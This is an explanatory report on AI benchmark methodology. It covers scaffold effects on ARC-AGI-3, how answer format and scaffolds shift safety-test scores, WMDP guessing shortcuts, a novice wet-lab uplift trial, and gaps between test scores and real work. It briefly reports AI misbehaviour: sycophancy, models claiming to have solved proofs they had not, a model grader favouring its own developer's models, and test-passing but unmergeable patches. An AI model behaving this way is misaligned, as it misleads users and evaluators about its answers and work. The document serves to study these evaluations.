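In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, so has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps 55 more for a contest on Kaggle.

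The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people, as the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. Ten members of the public tried each game. If the median tester who finished a level took $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level scores

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the median tester gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a model that finishes the first three levels at human pace and then gets stuck scores 40%. The score for a game is capped at 100%. Reasoning and running code don't count as actions, so a scaffold that lets the model build a copy of the game and practise in it can reduce the actions it takes in the real game without the practice lowering its score.

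ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI. The human figure means that at least two of the ten testers finished every game. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester scored about 48% on the public games under the scoring formula.

### The case for a minimal scaffold

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. A model could therefore keep notes in its replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40% and GPT-5.4 0.20%.

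This choice follows from Chollet's 2019 argument that developers can build skill at a task into a system. *ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways to do this. The first is to fit the system to particular games. To show how easy this is, ARC Prize released a program that gets full marks on the public games by replaying human moves. The second is to fit the system to this kind of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or giving it a scaffold that contains suitable strategies. Keeping games private prevents only the first, so ARC Prize excluded custom scaffolds from its official leaderboard.

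An early experiment supported this decision, though less strongly than the paper suggests. ARC Prize had researchers build scaffolds around three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The paper calls this clear evidence that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games either, so the scaffold did help on one new game.

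The paper also predicted that the companies would build the best general ideas from scaffolds into their own products, as they had with step-by-step reasoning. The rule became hard to apply once companies built memory features into their APIs.

### The first high scores

On launch day, the company Symbolica reported that Opus 4.6 scored 36.08% on the public games with Symbolica's scaffold, at a cost of $1,005. Without the scaffold, the model had scored 0.25% at a cost of $8,900, according to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the scaffold, a coordinating agent sends out other agents instead of playing the game itself. They report back in short summaries, which keeps the coordinating agent's own record of the game short.

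Symbolica said the scaffold was not specific to ARC. Chollet disagreed in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion started by lairv. He called the scaffold "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. A former developer of Symbolica's software replied that the underlying toolkit was general and that any scaffold has to describe how to use its tools for the task. Another commenter complained that the paper never defined exactly which scaffolds were valid.

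Symbolica's scaffold had already solved three of the 25 games before launch. On launch day it averaged 34% on those three and 36% on the other 22. Three games is a small sample, but these scores give no sign that the scaffold contained solutions to them. But the comparison can't settle Chollet's objection, because knowledge of how these games generally work would help on all 25.

Scores on the public games then rose quickly, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* records.

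| Date in 2026 | Scaffold | What it does | Public score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | DreamTeam | Six agents share files and a working model of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| 15 May | OpenClaw | A general agent program with memory and code tools | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| 15 July | baseline1 | Writes the game's rules as a program, checks them and plans with them | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | Tests suspected rules against past moves before acting | 99.9% | $654 |
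| 29 July | Tycho | Plays in one long conversation and can have a simulator built | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Most of these scores are self-reported, and the list doesn't separate the effect of newer models from that of better scaffolds. ARC Prize submitted the OpenClaw result itself. That result suggests that memory and code tools alone were not enough in May, at least in that set-up.

### What the standard scaffold discarded

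OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and found that it was slow and seemed to start over on every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this behavior to two features of the official scaffold.

The first was that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not to the plans behind them. If it had spent several thousand words working out that a blue block opened a door, it might have to work that out again on the next move.

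The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. In a long game, Sol lost the record of its early experiments with the controls.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning available on later turns. The second, compaction, replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, and the model continues from there. With these settings, Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

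OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the comparison used the same model and games, so it is better evidence about memory than most of the custom scaffolds' results. It doesn't show each setting's effect separately. It also covers only the public games, so the headline comparison with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard was between scores on different games.

In his reply, Chollet still ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But he accepted general settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He said that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but that this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

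ARC Prize defended its standard approach as the fairer way to compare models, but sending every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee equal conditions. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from differences in what the interfaces retained.

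### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with both scaffolds. The standard scaffold carried forward only what the model wrote in its notes. The Provider Adapter used OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

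| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

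Reasoning effort barely affected the score with the adapter, where the best and worst settings were about 3 points apart, compared with 45 points in the standard scaffold. ARC Prize scores a single run per setting, so small differences between adapter scores could easily be due to chance.

In the bottom row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter still added 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the history of the game. Running each setting without the other would confirm this.

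Better memory also made the runs cheaper. On the games that Astra solved in both scaffolds at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. Even so, the 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*. According to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the leaderboard shows only systems below that cost.

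News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that these scores came from different scaffolds and admitted that The Next Web, which published the article, had made the same comparison. But the headline overstates the harness's role. Astra beat Sol by 55 points in the standard scaffold, so the newer model was much better even without the adapter. Sol also scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, so those settings alone don't produce a score near 100%.

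### Why ARC Prize publishes both

After the Astra tests, ARC Prize decided to report results from both scaffolds and label them separately. The standard scaffold is for comparing models through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through that interface. It defines AGI as a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The adapter is for measuring how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

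There is a good case for the common interface. Without it, a company could improve its score by writing better summarising software, and outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the model. The retained reasoning is also hidden, so ARC Prize can't check what it contains. Writing useful notes is also a real ability. Astra, for example, invented a compact shorthand for object positions, the rules it had found and its planned moves.

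The adapter, however, is closer to what customers get, and in one respect closer to the human test, because people remember why they made their last move. ARC Prize's policy is to try to give humans and AI the same testing procedure, but a scaffold that erases a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage that no human tester had. The standard score is still better for comparing companies, provided their interfaces keep the same information. The 99.9% is more relevant to whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games at all, because the model achieved it without being told anything about the games.

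### Restoring memory or adding knowledge

Chollet's distinction works well in extreme cases. A scaffold that replays human moves gives the model the solutions. Retaining the model's reasoning gives it only what it has already worked out, and compaction gives it a shortened version. Neither adds a strategy for ARC-AGI-3 unless a company tunes its compaction on such games.

Code tools are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, then checked their predictions against what happened in the game. The model supplied all the knowledge in these programs, but the human testers could not run code or even use a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

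NVIDIA raised a similar problem in August with AVO, an agent it had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. NVIDIA presents this as evidence that a general scaffold can transfer to a new field, because AVO already had its memory and its supervisor, which steps in when the agent gets stuck, before it was used on ARC-AGI-3. However, NVIDIA borrowed parts of AVO's connection to the games from VISTA, a scaffold that others had already used on them. NVIDIA also warns against treating the rise from about 30% to 100% as the scaffold's contribution, because the reasoning setting and much else also differed.

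Amazon-style claims of a plain production tool need the same reading.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect public score for Opus 5 in Amazon's open-source agent toolkit, using basic tools such as a command line and file search. The model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. But the method of logging every move to a file and letting the model search it came from PRO-LONG, whose designers had developed it on ARC-AGI-3. The choice of how to arrange these general tools therefore drew on experience with the test.

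### Whether the public games are easier

Many of the highest scores come only from the public games, so it matters whether these are easier or harder than the hidden ones. ARC Prize has said both. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says the public games are intentionally easier for people and AI. The current testing policy says they are harder than the semi-private games and that readers should expect scores up to 15 points higher on the semi-private set.

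Sol's results fit the paper better. In the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. That difference could still be due to the choice of games, because Symbolica's scores varied so much from game to game that an average over 25 games has a standard error of about 6 points.

Even if the public and hidden games were equally hard, a score on the public games would be weaker evidence, because developers can study them while building a scaffold. This problem affects NVIDIA's and Strands Agents' results, which don't cover the hidden games, but not Astra's 99.9%.

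### Scores in December 2026

The gap between the two official scaffolds has remained large with newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these scores.

| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points with the standard scaffold but by only 2.5 with the adapter. The adapter scores are now too close to 100% to separate the best models, so the standard scaffold is more useful for ranking them, even if it understates what they can do.

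Purpose-built scaffolds scored well on hidden games in the Kaggle contest. In June, a team called Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python, an approach ARC Prize compared to the Duke scaffold. Tufa Labs later won the contest with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card and no internet access. Its agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that remained available when the model's context ran out.

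These results weaken the claim from March that custom scaffolds don't help on unseen games. They don't answer Chollet's broader objection, because the hidden games have the same format and maker as the public ones. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If a scaffold built for ARC-AGI-3 also raised scores on ARC-AGI-4 without changes, that would be much better evidence that the scaffold is general.

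## How format and scaffolding change the results of safety tests

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do, but safety tests mostly measure how it behaves, such as whether it relies on stereotypes or tells users what they want to hear. Other safety tests check whether it knows things that could help someone build a weapon. Many safety tests are multiple-choice, and developers usually run them by sending the model one question at a time without a scaffold. Customers may use the same model inside an agent that never shows it a list of options.

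### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold. The main study registered its hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 responses from six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and text search. In the second, called multi-agent, another copy of the model criticised the draft answer, and the first copy could then revise it. In the third, called map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls answered the parts, and a final call combined the results.

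| Test | What counts as safe | Direct score | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answering without relying on a stereotype | 90.8% | about −8 points |
| TruthfulQA | Choosing the truth over a common falsehood | 83.5% | −19.3 points |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 74.5% | +8.4 points |
| Sycophancy | Not choosing the answer the user favours | 33.8% | +0.4 points |

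Across all four tests, the models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. The ReAct and multi-agent scores were within 2 points of the direct score, the margin Gringras had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

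The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and the type of scaffold explained only 0.5%. The scaffold's small share is misleading because it is a share of the variance in single answers, as with the coding results from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points between scaffold scores, nearly all of it due to map-reduce. The benchmark's share is large mainly because models do much worse on the sycophancy test than on the bias test.

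### How the answer options got lost

Much of the map-reduce effect seems to have come from a change in question format. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half of which started from a question with answer options. The options reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers, so most workers answered an open question. The final call received the options again and had to fit the workers' answers to them.

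To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the total loss, nearly all of it for Opus and none for Llama. The workers also got an instruction to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery. A smaller comparison gave a similar result. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a version built with the LangChain toolkit, where the workers saw the original question.

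Running these multiple-choice tests through such a scaffold lowers the scores. But customers' ordinary requests have no answer options for the scaffold to lose, so the 7.3-point drop is a poor estimate of how much less safe the model would be on those requests.

### Safety scores rose without options

Gringras ran a separate format experiment with 4,400 responses from five of the models. Gringras fixed the design before collecting data but did not preregister it. The models answered the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

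| Test | With options | Without options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

MMLU scores fell, as in the earlier studies of ability, while all three safety scores rose. One possible reason is that a list of options shows the model the flattering, false or biased answer, which it would otherwise have to come up with itself. Gringras suggests this for sycophancy and TruthfulQA but didn't test it.

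Grading may also contribute to the gap between open and multiple-choice scores. A program read the letters in the multiple-choice answers, while a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open ones. If Gemini was lenient, the open scores are too high. A check of 30 open BBQ answers found no lenient marks, but a sample that small can't rule out a leniency rate of up to about 10%, which would be enough to explain the whole 4.8-point gap on BBQ. The differences of 5 to 20 points therefore reflect the combined effect of format and grading.

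The models' ranking also depended on whether the questions included answer options. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with options, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% without them. Each score comes from only 70 questions, asked in two set-ups.

### Opposite changes behind a stable average

In the main study, map-reduce hardly changed the average sycophancy score compared with answering directly, but it had large and opposite effects on two models. Opus's share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. This reduced Opus's lead over Llama 4 from 38 points to 2.4.

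Gringras examined how the models split the questions to look for an explanation. In this test, the user usually describes themselves and their views before asking for an opinion. The workers may not see those views unless the model copies them into the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama in 25.8%. When Opus did so, it gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time, compared with 46.0% otherwise. This correlation may not be causal, because the questions where a model repeats the user's views may differ from the rest in other ways.

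The multi-agent scaffold's average also hid a large change. Some BBQ passages state the answer, but others are ambiguous, and the correct response to those is that nobody can tell. With a critic looking for bias, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that state the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on ambiguous ones. Lost answer options can't explain this, because the scaffold kept them.

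Changing only the wording of a scaffold's review instructions can also change safety scores. In a further experiment that kept the number of model calls the same, the strongest warnings about bias lowered BBQ scores for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. The strongest warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores for all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points.

Opus 4.6, one of the tested models, helped build the study's software, so small choices in the code may have favoured it. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points and still highly significant. The scaffolds were simple and had no web search, and none of the four tests measures dangerous abilities. Gringras says the work most urgently needs repeating on tests of weapons-related knowledge.

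### Shortcuts in tests of dangerous knowledge

The best-known public test of this kind, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They cover knowledge close to, but not the same as, what an attacker would need, so that the test doesn't teach people how to carry out an attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) argues that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine facts into a working plan.

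Some of the biology questions can be answered from the options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that always picking the longest option, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right, whereas with random guessing they would all have been right on only about 20. Some of the models' success may reflect real knowledge, as with the Ukrainian law exam.

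*Deep Ignorance* used the test to check whether removing documents related to biological threats from training data works as a safeguard. It compared small models trained with and without those documents, scoring the guessable questions separately from the rest.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strictly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

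On the full test, the filtered model seems to have kept a fair amount of the unwanted knowledge, but it scores closer to chance on the questions that are harder to guess. In another version, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. The full test alone would have made the safeguard look weaker than it was.

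Removing the options can also make a model refuse. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, rewrote WMDP questions as open ones for two small models. The models refused many of the open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. They chose the right letter about equally often for questions they refused in open form and questions they didn't. The multiple-choice score therefore reflects a model's knowledge, but is little guide to whether it would give a user the answer.

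Refusals make a low score harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 80% of the others right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 32% and appears to know little. SecureBio, which runs biological hazard tests, therefore corrects scores for refusals. It reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refuse 35% to 90% of the questions on some of its tests.

Newer tests are harder to pass by guessing. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a model sees four to ten statements and must identify every correct one. Marking statements at random would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten. The older format is still in use. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports WMDP biology scores of 78% to 86% for four open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also uses WMDP, but cautions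 that differences in scores on its chemistry questions don't directly establish differences in the ability to misuse chemistry.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether language models help novices do laboratory work, which a test of knowledge can't show. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

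Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in the procedures and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

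Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based questions and design problems from eight biology benchmarks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. The study had only 57 participants, but its result is far outside the range that the laboratory trial found for physical work.

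Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between benchmark and laboratory results. Benchmarks use questions written by experts, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have used the models poorly. For example, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

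### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few people finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only late in the study. Participants used the models as advisers, but agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional scaffolds and tools.

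The trial was still informative about the models of its time. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after the forecasters saw the results and each other's estimates.

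### Decisions that rest on a threshold

A cut-off score means little unless the rule also specifies the answer format and the grading. If a regulator had required 95% on BBQ, GPT-5.2 (90.0%) and Llama 4 (94.2%) would have failed in Gringras's format experiment when given answer options, while all five models would have passed without them. Averaging several tests doesn't solve the problem. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, and concluded that such a score shouldn't decide whether a model is released. Gringras recommends reporting results for both formats and testing models in the scaffolds that customers will use.

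A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is more useful than a high one, which leaves open whether the model is dangerous in practice. Guessing and shortcuts only raise scores, so a model that still scores near chance probably lacks the knowledge, provided it was trying and didn't refuse. Leading models no longer score low enough to give this reassurance. In a METR (2026) post, one of the trial's organisers explains that companies could help rule out risks while models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks, but that models now beat experts on most of them.

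Developers therefore have to rely more on judgement and on studies with people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treats the underlying model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but below the threshold for novel ones. It calls the judgement about novel weapons much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR's outside review of the same decision for Mythos 5.1 points out that the decision depended on evaluations run by people.

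Such studies are so slow that four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run before each release. If a trial shows a larger risk than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights people have already downloaded.

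## Whether closed-test scores predict open-ended work

Models that scored well on biology benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial. Researchers have found similar gaps between test scores and performance on open-ended tasks in mathematics, software and office work. Recent results suggest that closed-test scores poorly predict how much open-ended work a model can do. The results give some support to using the scores to rank models, mainly when the models are far apart.

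### Final answers and proofs

By early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human contestants in mathematics contests that mark only the final answer, such as the AIME. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov and colleagues tested whether models could also write proofs, using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release. Each model tried every problem four times. Four experts with experience at or near national-team level marked the solutions out of seven, with two experts on each problem.

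The table shows seven of the eleven models. Of all eleven, the best earned 12.6 of the 42 points, or 30%, and seven earned less than 5%. The experts also tried having models do the marking, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution.

| Model | Experts' marks | o4-mini's marks | o3-mini's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 13.8 | 19.6 |
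| o3 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 20.4 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 12.8 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 |

On average, o3-mini awarded the eleven models 45% of the points, compared with 11% from the experts. o3-mini also ranked QwQ first, while the experts ranked it joint ninth. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. In October 2026, researchers were still studying whether models can mark such proofs reliably, as in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026).

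Some of the errors look like habits from final-answer tests. Models often noticed a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. That is enough to count domino coverings, as in the earlier example, but it isn't a proof. When a problem asked for all numbers with a certain property, QwQ correctly found that every even number qualifies, then gave only 2 as its final answer. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

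Comparing AIME and USA olympiad scores doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the olympiad, which students qualify for partly through the AIME, also has much harder problems. A model may have failed an olympiad problem because it couldn't solve it at all, in which case it would also have failed a version that asked only for the final answer.

The gap soon narrowed. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned at least 83% of the points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold medals. These were different systems at a different contest, so the 30% and the 83% don't measure one model's progress. Better use of existing models may also have helped narrow the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned a quarter of the points in the American contest, but *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites another 2025 paper whose title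 describes the model as capable of winning gold at the international one.

The 2025 result no longer describes the best models, since by November 2026 Claude had helped Levent Alpöge produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Inferring from high AIME scores that models could write olympiad proofs would have been a mistake in March 2025 but correct by July. Olympiad problems are still much easier than most open problems, however, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 3% on FrontierMath's open Erdős problems after nearly saturating a hard final-answer test.

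### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

On SWE-bench Verified, a patch (a proposed change to a program) succeeds if it passes the tests, but in a real project a maintainer also has to accept it. METR has compared these two standards twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a simple ReAct loop, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

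Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, so the evidence about passing code is thin. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, roughly a third of the time the original tasks took, so the agent's work was useful but incomplete.

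In the follow-up, METR (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them.

METR treats that 68% as the highest acceptance rate good patches could get in such a review, and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

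The adjustment could be off in either direction. Maintainers may have accepted some of the old human patches because they recognised them, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a common fault in the agents' work, which would favour the models.

Test scores predicted maintainers' acceptance of patches well only for one large improvement. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of issues with a passing patch rose from 30 to 51 out of 95, and acceptance also rose a lot. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 issues, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more issues than Opus 4, but its code was better. GPT-5 passed on 61 issues, about the same as Opus 4, but its code was substantially worse.

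METR also found that acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak. When it kept only the models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it expects better prompts to fix many of the faults. On this reading, the test scores overstated how useful the agents were as they were run, though with a good scaffold they might have done better than they did in the review.

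Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident in the benchmark, and in *Automating AI Research* (2026) he calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for coding ability. He cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% and says that most people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. METR tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its results don't contradict him about 2026 models. But the people Clark meets are hardly typical programmers, and high scores have been misleading before. In early 2025, when models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

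Automated tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different but valid solution may fail. METR checked failed patches for such cases and found them on one of 27 issues, too few to offset the gap.

### Professional projects

The maintainers judged small patches, with about 17 changed lines in the human versions. Other benchmarks use whole projects. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, based on work professionals had already done for their jobs. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

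Programs do most of the grading. Many first check a basic condition, such as whether a cutting tool would hit the workpiece, then give zero to work that fails and measure the quality of the rest. Sun and colleagues reject tasks with no checkable target. They would exclude "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept a task to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the copy with the original.

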